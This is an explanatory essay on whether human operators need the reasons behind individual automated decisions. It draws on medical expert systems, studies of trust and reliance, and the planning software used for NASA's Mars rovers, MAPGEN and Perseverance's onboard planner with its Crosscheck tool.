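# Do operators of automated systems need to know the reasons for each decision?

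## What operators ask for when they ask for reasons

Automated systems plan drives for Mars rovers, advise air traffic controllers on keeping aircraft apart, estimate risks to hospital patients and write software. In most of these settings, a human operator supervises the system and can accept, change or reject its decisions. Operators often want the system's rationale, meaning the reasons behind one particular decision, and designers have tried to supply it since the 1970s. It is less clear whether operators need it. A rationale takes effort to produce and time to read, and it can lead an operator to accept a decision that she should have rejected.

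*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes informal trials from the spring of 1979 in which medical students and fellows ran the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommends doses of a heart drug, and asked aloud any question that came to mind. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but an effective dose is close to a poisonous one. One participant, reviewing the recommendations, asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" The program had no medical reason it could print, so Swartout explained that the patient had an operation coming up and that surgery can make people more sensitive to the drug.

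Swartout's answer was a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good, whether or not the system used those reasons to reach it. An explanation describes how the system reached the decision. In this case, the explanation might have been that the record shows planned surgery and the program has a step that lowers the dose in such cases. The participant needed the justification to judge whether the reduction made medical sense. She would have needed the explanation to find out whether the program had lowered the dose because of the surgery or because of a mistyped laboratory value.

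Explanations can also fail in ways the listener cannot detect. A faithful explanation matches what produced the decision, while a plausible one convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers who work on language software to keep such criteria separate. Swartout had encountered a simple form of the problem decades earlier. Some programmers attached a prepared English sentence to each part of a program, which users would see when they asked what the program was doing. If a programmer later changed the code but forgot to update the sentence, users still saw an explanation that was as convincing as before but no longer true.

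### Expert systems that replayed their rules

The first systems to give reasons routinely were expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The best known is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. It held hundreds of if-then rules, most of them with a number for the strength of the evidence. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that draw conclusions about identity, then checked whether each rule's conditions were met, which set up further goals. When it needed a fact about the patient, it prompted the physician to enter it. A "history tree" recorded every goal, the rules tried for it, and whether each rule had succeeded or failed.

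*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a sample consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. The program replies that it is trying to determine the category of the organism, then gives Rule 037 in English. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection did not begin in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. When the physician types WHY again, the program goes up one level in its reasoning and explains that Rule 003 uses the category to identify the organism.

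The HOW command goes down the tree instead. When the physician asks how MYCIN reached its conclusion about oxygen, it cites Rule 027 and the rule's strength of .8. When he asks the same about the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question he had answered.

MYCIN produced its English explanations from the rules themselves. Every rule combined elements from a library of 60, and each element had a template for turning it into words. Because MYCIN displayed the same rule it had just applied, its explanations accurately reported which rules it used, whereas prepared sentences could stop matching what the program did.

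*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports a survey of 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, and 61 were Stanford faculty or local physicians who had not. The physicians rated 15 possible demands on a consultation program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions ranked first, with a mean of 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second to last, at −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gives advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

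That conclusion goes further than the ratings support. Nobody asked these physicians to choose between a program that gave explanations and a more accurate one that did not, or observed them using either. The sample came from around one medical school, and only 41% of the second group's questionnaires were returned. The wording also left unclear what the respondents meant by "explain". Teach and Shortliffe advised designers that a program should justify its recommendations in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", but a false account can be both. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) described a different use for explanations, which is to let people examine a program's reasoning when errors occur. Persuasiveness is of little help there, because a convincing but false explanation would hide the faulty rule.

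A faithful replay of the rules could not explain why the rules held. Clancey found this when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, as he describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One of his examples is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight years old. A rule-based program can cite this rule, but the rule doesn't include the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. A physician who has seen only the rule can't weigh discolored teeth against a dangerous infection that no other available drug will treat.

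Clancey also found that MYCIN's answers covered only rules and goals. If the program asked about alcoholism before steroids, the cause could be just the order in which people had typed in the rules, though a student might take it for medical strategy. Clancey notes that physicians themselves often could not say why the rules they followed were correct.

Swartout compares a program that lacks the reasons for its steps to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The cake still turns out well because whoever wrote the recipe did the reasoning. The old Digitalis Advisor multiplied the dose by 0.75 if the patient's blood calcium was above a set level. When a user asked why it requested the calcium value, the program printed its place in the procedure: it was beginning therapy, therefore checking sensitivities, and therefore checking sensitivity due to calcium.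 The answer was accurate, but a physician could learn almost nothing from it about whether the adjustment was wise.

Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advisor program and recorded its reasons for each piece of code. He supplied it with two bodies of knowledge. The first described how high calcium, low potassium and digitalis each increase the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous rhythm. The second held general principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug when the patient has a condition that worsens the drug's harmful effects. XPLAIN searched the causal facts for conditions that fit this principle, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a dose check for each. When a user asked why the program needed the potassium value, the answer now included the causal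 chain from low potassium to fibrillation and the resulting reduction in dose.

XPLAIN's answers were justifications, and they were faithful because the code had been generated from the medical knowledge they cited. But somebody had to write down all of that knowledge beforehand. Swartout rebuilt major portions of the digitalis program this way and judged the new explanations better than the old ones. Comparing the texts cannot show whether physicians who read the new explanations would choose better doses.

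Most current systems learn from data and have neither rules a person can read nor a stored record of how they derived each result. Their designers offer substitutes, such as feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a result, or a language model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer. Either can be plausible without accurately describing how the system reached its result.

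### What trust rests on

Swartout assumed, as many designers have since, that a clear account of how a system reached its results helps to build trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. They measure reliance, which is a behavior, by counting how often the operator accepts the system's decisions. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but an operator may trust an autopilot and still not rely on it because she has no time to engage it. Reliance also depends on self-confidence, since people who think highly of their own skill tend to keep manual control of a system they distrust.

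Lee and See divide the grounds for trust in automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including how reliable and predictable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation and make sense to the operator. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that purpose. The reasons for a single decision bear mostly on process. A physician who read Rule 037 on the screen learned how MYCIN was reasoning about one organism, but not how often MYCIN was right.

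People also infer one basis for trust from another. An operator who has watched a system succeed for months tends to assume that its methods are sound, and one who finds its methods sensible will expect it to succeed. Reasons and a good record can therefore partly substitute for each other, though Lee and See report that trust that has only one basis tends to be fragile.

Some findings suggest how reasons could help. Operators keep using faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance, and a small fault with unpredictable effects can damage trust more than a large but constant one. An explanation that tells operators when a system is likely to fail would let them use it the rest of the time. Other findings suggest that reasons could also mislead operators. In one study, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when the aid included detailed pictures, and people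 judge websites partly by layout and color. A fluent rationale could similarly raise trust regardless of the quality of the decision.

The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted its automated navigation system too much. When the system malfunctioned, they did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills had too little trust and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". They add that the most reliable automation sometimes needs algorithms that operators can hardly understand. In such cases, they suggest, a simpler, less capable system may give better results overall because its operators can tell when to depend on it, though they leave open how often that happens.

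### Counting right decisions

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's decisions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. An invented example shows why researchers have to measure it separately from trust and acceptance. In it, an aid makes the right recommendation in 80 of 100 cases. The task, like choosing a route or a treatment, often has more than one right answer, so an operator can reject good advice and still decide well. When this operator rejects a recommendation, good or bad, she decides correctly half the time. She works through 100 cases without reasons, then 100 similar cases in which the aid displays its reasons.

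| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 | 16 |
| All recommendations accepted | 70 | 82 |
| Recommendations rejected | 30 | 18 |
| Right decisions after rejecting | 15 | 9 |
| Right decisions in total | 75 | 75 |

Acceptance rises from 70 to 82, but the number of right decisions stays at 75. A designer who looked only at acceptance would report a success, as would one who found through a questionnaire that the operator's trust had risen. The value of higher trust depends on which additional recommendations the operator accepts because of it.

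In this case, the operator accepts more advice when given reasons but is worse at choosing what to reject, and the two effects cancel out. The aid is right 80% of the time and the operator alone 50%, so accepting more advice would help her even if she picked it at random. Randomly accepting 70 recommendations, as many as she accepted without reasons, would give 71 right decisions on average. Randomly accepting 82, as many as she accepted with reasons, would give 74.6. Her judgment about what to reject therefore added four right decisions without reasons, but less than half of one with them. Schoeffer's *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* makes the general point that people can become more accurate by following advice blindly, without getting better at telling good advice from bad. If this operator had accepted everything, she would have been right 80 times, more often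 than in either condition. If she had accepted only the 80 right recommendations, she would have been right 90 times.

Splitting her acceptance rate by the quality of the advice shows the loss. With reasons, she accepted 82.5% of the right recommendations, up from 75% without them, and 80% of the wrong ones, up from 50%. Researchers call rejecting right advice under-reliance and accepting wrong advice over-reliance, so her under-reliance fell and her over-reliance rose.

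Cruder tests can miss this. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several signs of excessive reliance that researchers use. The example just meets one of them, an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy (82 against 80), and narrowly avoids another, a higher acceptance rate for wrong advice than for right advice. An acceptance rate close to the system's accuracy can look like well-matched trust, but it reveals the least about how accurate the person's decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an aid that is right 66.7% of the time and a person who follows it 66.7% of the time. She is right in every case if she overrides the aid only when it is wrong and corrects it each time, but her accuracy is 33.3% if she overrides it only when it is right.

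The acceptance rate also overstates the aid's influence, since an operator may accept a recommendation that she would have chosen anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance over disagreements only, as γ = Pr[a = y<sup>AI</sup> | y<sup>AI</sup> ≠ y<sup>H</sup>], the probability that the final decision a follows the AI's recommendation y<sup>AI</sup> when the human recommendation y<sup>H</sup> differs. If the operator in the example would have made 50 of her 82 accepted decisions unaided, she followed the aid against her own view in the other 32. If she also disagreed with all 18 recommendations she rejected, there were 50 disagreements, and γ is 32/50, or 64%.

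To measure this, experimenters ask people to decide before seeing the advice and again afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the informative cases into four outcomes. A person whose first answer was right can keep it despite wrong advice or give it up, and a person whose first answer was wrong can accept correct advice or reject it.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used measures of this kind. The results give little support to the idea that explanations generally help. Requiring people to think before they saw the advice improved appropriate reliance, as did a second opinion. Explanations built from similar examples or from feature attributions had no effect in the studies the review groups under those methods. Most of the experiments tested people with no stake in the outcome and little knowledge of the task.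 Participants in 20 of the 22 were lay people or online crowd workers, and the other two experiments recruited people with expertise in the task or in using AI.

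## Mars rover planners who did not use the full automatic plan

NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers landed on Mars in January 2004. The people who planned the rovers' work each day had expertise and a stake in the outcome, unlike most participants in reliance experiments. Their planning program, MAPGEN, could fill a whole day's schedule by itself, but they rarely let it do so. Its developers say this was partly because the resulting plans were hard to explain to other people.

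### The daily plan and the approval meeting

In *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues describe the planning job from the developers' point of view. During the main part of the mission, staff on Earth had 19.5 hours of each Martian day, or sol (about 24 hours and 40 minutes), to study the latest data, decide what the rover should do next and prepare its commands. Scientists requested more observations than the rover could make so that the final plan would use all of the rover's time and energy.

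A specialist called the Tactical Activity Planner merged these requests with engineering work, such as testing a heater, and produced a timed schedule. The schedule had to stay within the rover's resources and obey flight rules, such as a ban on moving the arm while the rover is driving. The planner then presented it at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticized it and, if all went well, accepted it with minor changes.

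The planner had to understand the plan, defend it and sign off on it. Even if she trusted the software completely, she needed reasons to give her colleagues. In early user tests, when the software built a plan in one go, people found it too difficult to analyze in the time they had.

### Three levels of automation

MAPGEN joined an existing plan editor to an automated planning engine. The engine treated the start and end of each activity as unknown times linked by constraints. Some constraints came from the flight rules and the makeup of each activity. Others came from scientists, who might want several atmospheric measurements at least 30 minutes apart. MAPGEN added more constraints as it planned. If two activities could not overlap and nothing determined which should come first, it chose an order and kept to it.

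The planner could hand over as much of the work as she liked:

- **Plan all** left everything to the software, which searched for a plan with as many observations as possible. If an activity took more effort to fit in than its priority allowed, the software left it out.
- **Plan selected goals** added a group of requests to the existing plan. The planner picked them from the "hopper", a list of requests that were not yet scheduled.
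- **Place selected goals** added one activity as close as possible to a time that the planner had chosen.

Bresina and colleagues report that Plan all produced plans that were near-optimal in the number of observations they included, but planners rarely used it. The developers give two reasons. The plans tended to lack "an intuitive structure", which made them hard to explain at the approval meeting, and they often did not fully meet preferences that nobody had specified in the software.

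MAPGEN did not accept many of these preferences as input. A scientist could require three images of the atmosphere to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but could not ask for the widest possible spacing. She could restrict a spectrometer reading to between 10:00 and 15:00, but could not ask for a time close to noon. Planners also cared about how a plan used resources over the day and how hard it would be to turn into commands. The developers considered it infeasible to write down everything that made a plan good.

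### How much the explanation problem mattered

This is a field report by the people who built the system, not an experiment. Bresina and colleagues give no figure for "rarely", and they did not compare planners who had explanations with planners who had none. They also do not say which of their two reasons mattered more. In an earlier draft, they wrote that the structure of the plans "did not allow" planners to explain them, but in the final version they wrote only that it made explaining them difficult.

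The two reasons are hard to separate. Suppose a scientist asks at the meeting why her spectrometer reading is scheduled for 10:15 when noon would be better. The accurate explanation is that MAPGEN had no information about her preference. That gives the planner a reason to change the plan but doesn't help defend it. Better explanations might therefore have led planners to correct automatic plans faster without accepting more of them. If MAPGEN had been given the scientists' preferences, they might have raised fewer objections and the planner would have had less to explain.

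The early user tests are the best evidence that the difficulty of understanding the plans mattered in its own right. A planner who cannot analyze a plan in time cannot responsibly approve it, however good it is. But it is unclear whether the planners who avoided "plan all" relied on the software too little. The automatic plans did well on the number of observations, but the developers report no scores for how well they met the other preferences. Planners who expected to repair many of these plans may have been right to build their own.

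Other NASA researchers emphasize different obstacles. Smith (2012), in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, argues that the planning software entered the process too late. When a planning session starts, scientists do not yet know what is achievable or which goals they value most. They find out by proposing and comparing options, and a program that needs a finished list of goals cannot help them do that. McCurdy, Pyrzak and Vera (2006), in *The design of efficient ground software tools*, blame the user interface and write that a lack of attention to how people work with computers held back solid technology.

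The full automatic planner later had less to do because the work changed. *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009) reports that planning the activities for one sol initially took up to four hours. After months of experience, staff began each shift with a skeleton plan, an Excel spreadsheet that blocked out the main periods of activity and predicted the energy balance. They could often make one in under 15 minutes, and detailed planning for as many as three sols then often took less than 45 minutes. Most of the time, work in MAPGEN had become "a simple plan inspection process". This could explain why planners had little use for the full automatic planner in later years, but not why they avoided it in the first months.

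Barrett and colleagues add that managers sometimes waived a flight rule, for instance when it did not apply to the rover's situation. Planning programs often treat such rules as absolute, so a plan can meet the software's criteria but be more restrictive than the mission needs.

*The Challenges of Interactive Science Planning* (Smith, 2013) reports that planners rarely used MAPGEN's automated planning, but it credits the tool with a significant improvement in science return and lists its editing functions as useful. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that staff were still planning with MAPGEN every day more than two years into the mission.

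### Understanding a plan by building it

Planners often used "plan selected goals" instead, adding a few requests at a time. According to Bresina and colleagues, repeating this operation produced a result similar to that of "plan all". Planners found it more intuitive, in part because they could adjust the plan and understand it as it grew. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any moment, which is useful when a deadline is close.

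Working in steps gave the planner some of what an explanation would have. By the time of the meeting, she had chosen which requests to add first and had watched each group go into the plan. If a colleague asked why an observation was late in the day, she might remember what was already scheduled when she added it. MAPGEN made each change easier to follow by keeping activities as close as possible to their previous times. If it had rearranged the whole schedule after every addition, she would have had a new plan to study each time.

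The developers do not say how many observations planners lost by working this way, or how much longer it took. If the results were as similar as the developers suggest, the planners gave up little by rejecting full automation. They could also apply preferences that the software lacked.

But planners who watched a plan grow still could not see all of its constraints. Each time MAPGEN added activities, it also fixed the order of some that could not overlap, and its screen did not show these choices. They stayed in force when the planner later tried to add something else, so an activity could fail to fit because of an arbitrary choice she had never seen.

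### Nogoods: accurate explanations that planners could not use

When an addition failed, MAPGEN could produce a nogood, which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold. Its nogoods were minimal, meaning that removing any one constraint would make the rest compatible.

In MAPGEN, these conflicts were all about time. Each constraint in a nogood requires a minimum gap between two points in the schedule, and together they form a loop that returns to its starting point. If the points occur at times t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub>, …, t<sub>n</sub>, the first constraint requires t<sub>2</sub> − t<sub>1</sub> ≥ l<sub>1</sub>, the next requires t<sub>3</sub> − t<sub>2</sub> ≥ l<sub>2</sub>, and the last requires t<sub>1</sub> − t<sub>n</sub> ≥ l<sub>n</sub>. The left-hand sides add up to zero, because each time appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The constraints can therefore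 hold together only if

l<sub>1</sub> + l<sub>2</sub> + … + l<sub>n</sub> ≤ 0.

If the sum is positive, no schedule can satisfy them all. Some gaps can be negative, because a limit on how late something may happen becomes a negative minimum gap in the opposite direction.

Bresina and Morris (2006), in *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies*, work through an example based on a real planning problem from the mission. A planner wants to add a measurement with the X-ray spectrometer on the rover's arm. The plan already contains another X-ray measurement, then one with a Mössbauer spectrometer, which is also on the arm, and a radio session with an orbiter at a fixed time. The new measurement has to come before the other two. In simplified form, the conflict looks like this:

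| From | To | Minimum gap (seconds) | Source of the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of plan | Start of new X-ray measurement | 0 | Scientists |
| Start of new X-ray measurement | Its end | 31,159 | Steps of the activity |
| End of new X-ray measurement | Start of existing X-ray measurement | 0 | Scientists |
| Start of existing X-ray measurement | Its end | 29,440 | Steps of the activity |
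| End of existing X-ray measurement | Start of Mössbauer measurement | 0 | Scientists |
| Start of Mössbauer measurement | Mössbauer instrument switched on | 220 | Steps of the activity |
| Mössbauer instrument switched on | Start of radio session | 420 | MAPGEN's choice of order |

The gaps add up to 61,239 seconds, or about 17 hours. The radio session comes only 44,874 seconds, or about 12.5 hours, after the start of the plan. The new measurement therefore misses the session by 16,365 seconds, or just over four and a half hours.

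The original nogood for this conflict had 49 constraints. MAPGEN broke each measurement into smaller steps, such as moving the arm, switching on the instrument and collecting data, and the nogood included the constraints on every step. The rules against overlapping activities added more constraints. Other nogoods during the mission involved hundreds of constraints, and some of them included constraints from large parts of the plan that had little to do with what the planner wanted to add.

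These nogoods were faithful explanations because they identified exactly which constraints had blocked the addition. But Bresina and colleagues report that only the developers consulted them while building plans, and did so to debug the software. A planner under time pressure could not read hundreds of constraints, let alone work out which one to change.

The same planners did find nogoods useful in the Constraint Editor, a separate tool for entering the scientists' timing requirements. Nogoods there contained only those requirements and whole activities, without smaller steps or hidden choices of order. They were as accurate as the long ones, but short enough to read and made up of things the planners already knew about.

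### Making the explanations shorter

Bresina and colleagues proposed compressing the long nogoods. Their method first replaces the smaller steps of an activity with its total duration. For the new X-ray measurement, nine constraints become a single gap of 31,159 seconds. The method then merges each run of durations and scientists' requirements, which the planner should already know, into a single chunk, so that MAPGEN's own ordering choices stand out. On examples from the mission, the two steps typically made a nogood about ten times shorter.

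The worked example shrank less. Bresina and Morris had already reduced its 49 constraints to 30 by simplifying the software's description of rover activities. Compression then reduced the 30 to nine: the seven in the table and two that fix the times of the plan's start and the radio session.

A summary can leave out what a planner needs, so Bresina and colleagues suggested letting planners expand any part of the summary they found mystifying. A planner could then read the summary first and consult the full account only where she had doubts.

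Bresina and Morris then turned the compressed nogood into two statements in English. The existing X-ray measurement would have to start at least 31,159 seconds into the plan to make room for the new one, but it could start no later than 14,794 seconds in, mainly because MAPGEN had placed the switching on of the Mössbauer instrument before the radio session. The program recommended removing the Mössbauer measurement, adding the new X-ray measurement and then putting the Mössbauer measurement back. After these steps, MAPGEN moved the Mössbauer measurement after the radio session, and the rover could do everything in the plan.

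Without that information, a planner might have concluded that the rover had no time for the new measurement, or dropped another observation to make room. Knowing the reason could have improved the decision as well as the planner's ability to defend it. But this is one example, chosen by Bresina and Morris, who designed the method. They had not tested the explanations on mission planners, who were few and busy. They also warn that a recommendation can fail because of a conflict elsewhere in the plan. Their method covered only conflicts that appeared as soon as MAPGEN applied the new activity's constraints, not cases in which MAPGEN tried several positions and each failed for a different reason.

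### Explaining a plan that works

Bresina and colleagues call the need for better explanations the "clearest lesson" of their observations. They thought it especially important to explain why MAPGEN could not do something, such as insert an activity at a particular time, and that this would have helped greatly in training too. Planners faced a different problem with plan all, because at the approval meeting they had to explain the structure of a plan that worked. Such a plan contains no contradiction, so there is no nogood to display and compression cannot help.

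Smith describes how software could answer the scientists' questions. To explain why an activity is in the plan, the software can trace what that activity makes possible, step by step, until it reaches one of the scientists' goals. To explain why one activity comes before another, it can trace the constraints that connect them. Smith points out that this second trace shows only that the order is necessary given the plan's other decisions, and that a different plan might reverse it.

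If a scientist asks why the plan leaves out her observation, the software may need to plan again with the observation included and compare the two plans. It could then report which other goals or preferences she would have to give up. This is called a contrastive explanation because it answers the question "why this rather than that?" Engineers later built a tool called Crosscheck to answer related questions about the Perseverance rover's planner.

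The designers of the next Mars planning tools, for the Phoenix lander and the Mars Science Laboratory rover, gave people more control as well as more explanation. In *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble*, Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues (2006) drew on a 90-day study of how staff operated Spirit and Opportunity. They found that users must be able to explain a plan to their colleagues, and that it can be disconcerting when activities jump around "for an apparently unknown reason". In their design, the software lists conflicts and tries to explain their causes, but repairs the plan only when the user asks. It then marks every activity it has moved, and the user can undo the changes.

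## How Perseverance's operators came to trust its onboard planner

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021. On October 5, 2023, its operators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) handed much of its daily scheduling to software on the rover, which can change the day's plan without their approval. They have used it ever since, apart from planned breaks. Operators of the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity, by contrast, rarely let their planning software, MAPGEN, schedule a whole day. Before the handover, JPL's engineers had spent about two years testing Perseverance's software and had built Crosscheck, a tool that explains why an activity did not fit into a schedule.

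### Time and energy lost to fixed schedules

Earlier rovers followed a master sequence, a list of commands that fixed when the rover would wake up, heat its motors, drive and go back to sleep. Operators could not predict exactly how long each activity would take, so they allowed extra time. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities finished on average 28% sooner than predicted.

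The rover could not use the time it gained by finishing a drive early. If a drive allotted 100 minutes took only 72, the rover waited for the next command. Waiting also drained the battery, because Perseverance's computer, even when idle, uses more power awake than the rover's generator supplies. The battery recharges only while the rover sleeps.

The onboard planner schedules activities within limits set by operators instead of at fixed times. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the old master sequence starts a set of observations at exactly 11:54:30. Under the new system, operators specify that the observations should take about 53 minutes and fall between 11:30 and 13:30. They can add conditions, such as that photographs of the rover's new surroundings must come after the drive. When one activity ends early, the software can start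 the next one sooner or let the rover sleep. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes the aim as wasting less time and energy by making scheduling decisions on the spot.

### A scheduler that never changes its mind

The onboard planner's scheduler takes activities in order of priority and places each one at a time that satisfies all the constraints. It never moves or removes an activity it has already placed, although it can build a new schedule later in the day.

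This method can miss good schedules. Suppose one measurement with the rover's arm could run at 10:00 or 12:00, and the scheduler places it at 10:00. A second measurement has lower priority, also needs the arm, and can run only at 10:00. The scheduler leaves it out, even though both would have fitted if the first had gone at 12:00.

The designers accepted such losses because the rover's computer is slow and has other work to do. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, estimate that the scheduler runs several thousand times slower on that computer than on a typical laptop. Reconsidering earlier choices would take too long.

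The simple method also makes the scheduler's decisions easier to explain. The scheduler places each activity based only on that activity's constraints, the limits on the whole plan, and the activities already in place. Copilot, a scheduling program on Earth, uses the same core algorithm, so operators can see roughly how a plan will turn out before they send it to Mars.

### How Crosscheck finds the reason for a failure

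Operators treat every activity they enter as mandatory, so when Copilot leaves one out, they want to know why. Crosscheck finds the earliest point in the scheduling order at which the activity no longer fits, then identifies the constraints that conflict at that point.

Crosscheck first does a binary search, which halves the range of possibilities with each run of the scheduler. Suppose the missing activity is sixteenth in order of priority. Crosscheck runs the scheduler with only activities 1 to 7 and then tries to add the missing one. It fits, so the obstacle must come later. The missing activity does not fit with activities 1 to 11 in place, but it fits with 1 to 9 and not with 1 to 10. Activity 10 therefore took the last usable place. The search needed four runs, whereas adding activities one at a time to an empty schedule would have needed 11.

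The search works because the scheduler never moves an activity once it is placed. Activities 1 to 7 occupy the same places whether the list ends at 7 or at 15, so a longer list usually leaves less room. The exception is when one activity makes another possible, for example by stowing the drill. Crosscheck ignores this kind of requirement until the list includes every higher-priority activity that could meet it, because checking sooner could report a failure too early.

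Activity 10 may not be the only obstacle. If an operator moves it, activity 12 might take the same place, and she would have to consult Crosscheck again.

In the second step, Crosscheck examines seven types of constraint, including allowed start times, activities that have to come first, equipment that only one activity can use at a time, and radio sessions with orbiters. For each type, the scheduler has calculated when the activity could run. If no time satisfies all seven, the activity fails. Crosscheck looks for the smallest set of constraints that have no time in common. It checks each type alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and stops when it finds a conflict.

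In an invented example, an activity has three constraints. It must start between 10:00 and 11:00. It must also wait for another activity to finish, which limits its start to between 11:30 and 15:00. Finally, it needs the arm, which is available for a start between 09:00 and 13:00.

| Constraints considered | Start times that remain |
|---|---|
| Start window | 10:00–11:00 |
| Prerequisite | 11:30–15:00 |
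| Arm | 09:00–13:00 |
| Start window and arm | 10:00–11:00 |
| Prerequisite and arm | 11:30–13:00 |
| Start window and prerequisite | None |

Each constraint can be met on its own, but no time satisfies both the start window and the prerequisite, whether or not the arm is free. An operator could move the prerequisite to finish before 11:00 or extend the start window. Extending it to 12:00 would let the activity start between 11:30 and 12:00. A message listing all three constraints would have been accurate, but she might have wasted time trying to free the arm.

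Crosscheck keeps its conflicting sets short by merging all the constraints of each type before it compares types. With seven types, it has at most 127 combinations to check. It then shows which resources or rover states are in conflict. Agrawal and colleagues report that in realistic plans the conflicting set never contained more than three types, whereas MAPGEN's sets of conflicting constraints, called nogoods, could be far longer.

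An activity can pass this test and still fail because it would drain the battery too far. Several earlier activities may have used the energy, so Crosscheck lists everything that used energy up to a chosen time, with the largest user first. In one screen that Agrawal and colleagues reproduce, ten items had used energy before 08:50, and heating for the drive system and the arm accounted for more than 90% of the total. An operator who sees this can try moving a drive or arm activity to later in the day, when the air is warmer and heating takes less energy.

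### What Crosscheck leaves unexplained

Crosscheck's conflict sets always reflect the scheduler's actual reason for leaving an activity out, because Crosscheck finds them by running the scheduler itself and reports the same condition the scheduler acted on, that no time satisfies the constraints. The energy list is less exact. If the battery was full at some point in the morning, whatever used energy before then did not contribute to a shortage in the afternoon, but the 2020 version of the list still included it.

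Even a faithful conflict set explains a failure only by the activities already scheduled. In the earlier example of two arm measurements, Crosscheck would correctly show that the arm was busy at 10:00, but an operator might conclude that the rover had no time for both. She would have to notice from the timeline that the first measurement could move to 12:00. Agrawal and colleagues left explicit suggestions of such moves for future work.

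Crosscheck also does not justify the priorities or the constraints. It can show that activity 10 came first, but not that it mattered more to the mission. If an operator forgets to enter a constraint, there is no failure to explain, so she has to notice that an activity is in an impossible place, which Agrawal and colleagues say is usually easy.

Crosscheck explains a schedule made on Earth, but the rover may do something different. Connell and colleagues note that simulations on Earth depend on predicted temperatures and battery charge, while the onboard planner responds to actual conditions.

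During development, the future users met every week to build plans, run them through Copilot and diagnose the failures with Crosscheck. Agrawal and colleagues report that the users could usually tell what to change from reading only the short note attached to each missing activity. People without a background in scheduling found some of the terms unfamiliar, and they needed to know that Copilot works in order of priority. The developers give no figures and did not compare these users with others who saw only the schedule. But these users were the people who would do the job, and they could check each explanation by making a change and rerunning the scheduler.

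### Testing decisions that nobody reviews

Crosscheck helps operators before they send a plan to the rover, which then revises its schedule about 16 times a day on average (Chien, 2026, *Trusted AI on Mars*). Operators cannot approve each revision because a signal can take around 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. Parjan and Gaines, who worked on the software, write that operators' trust in it "is earned through thorough flight software verification and validation".

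One of their tests used a chain of activities. Activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished, whether or not B had succeeded. Activity D could run only if C had finished or was not in the schedule, and E depended on D in the same way. When an engineer sent a command that made A fail, the scheduler correctly dropped C and still ran D and E, so one failure did not end the day's activities. JPL chose this structure because operators planned to use it for drives.

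Activities can end early, run late or fail, and temperatures and battery charge vary, so engineers could not test every possible day. They tested individual capabilities, such as heating and waking up, and converted real plans from the rover's first years on Mars to run under the new software. They had these plans because the software entered service late, although an original goal had been to start using it 90 days after landing.

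Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, report 182 completed test cases. Testing produced 59 problem reports about the onboard planner, and flight had produced six anomaly reports by early 2025. Several of the critical problems in testing concerned heating, which depends on the time of day and on whether the rover is asleep. Engineers fixed some problems in the software and handled others by giving operators new rules.

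The fall from 59 to six is encouraging, but the numbers are hard to compare because testers were deliberately looking for problems. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, uses a wider count that includes anomalies in new procedures and software on Earth, and attributes 25 of the mission's 159 anomalies over the same period to the change. None of the 25 made operators go back to the old system.

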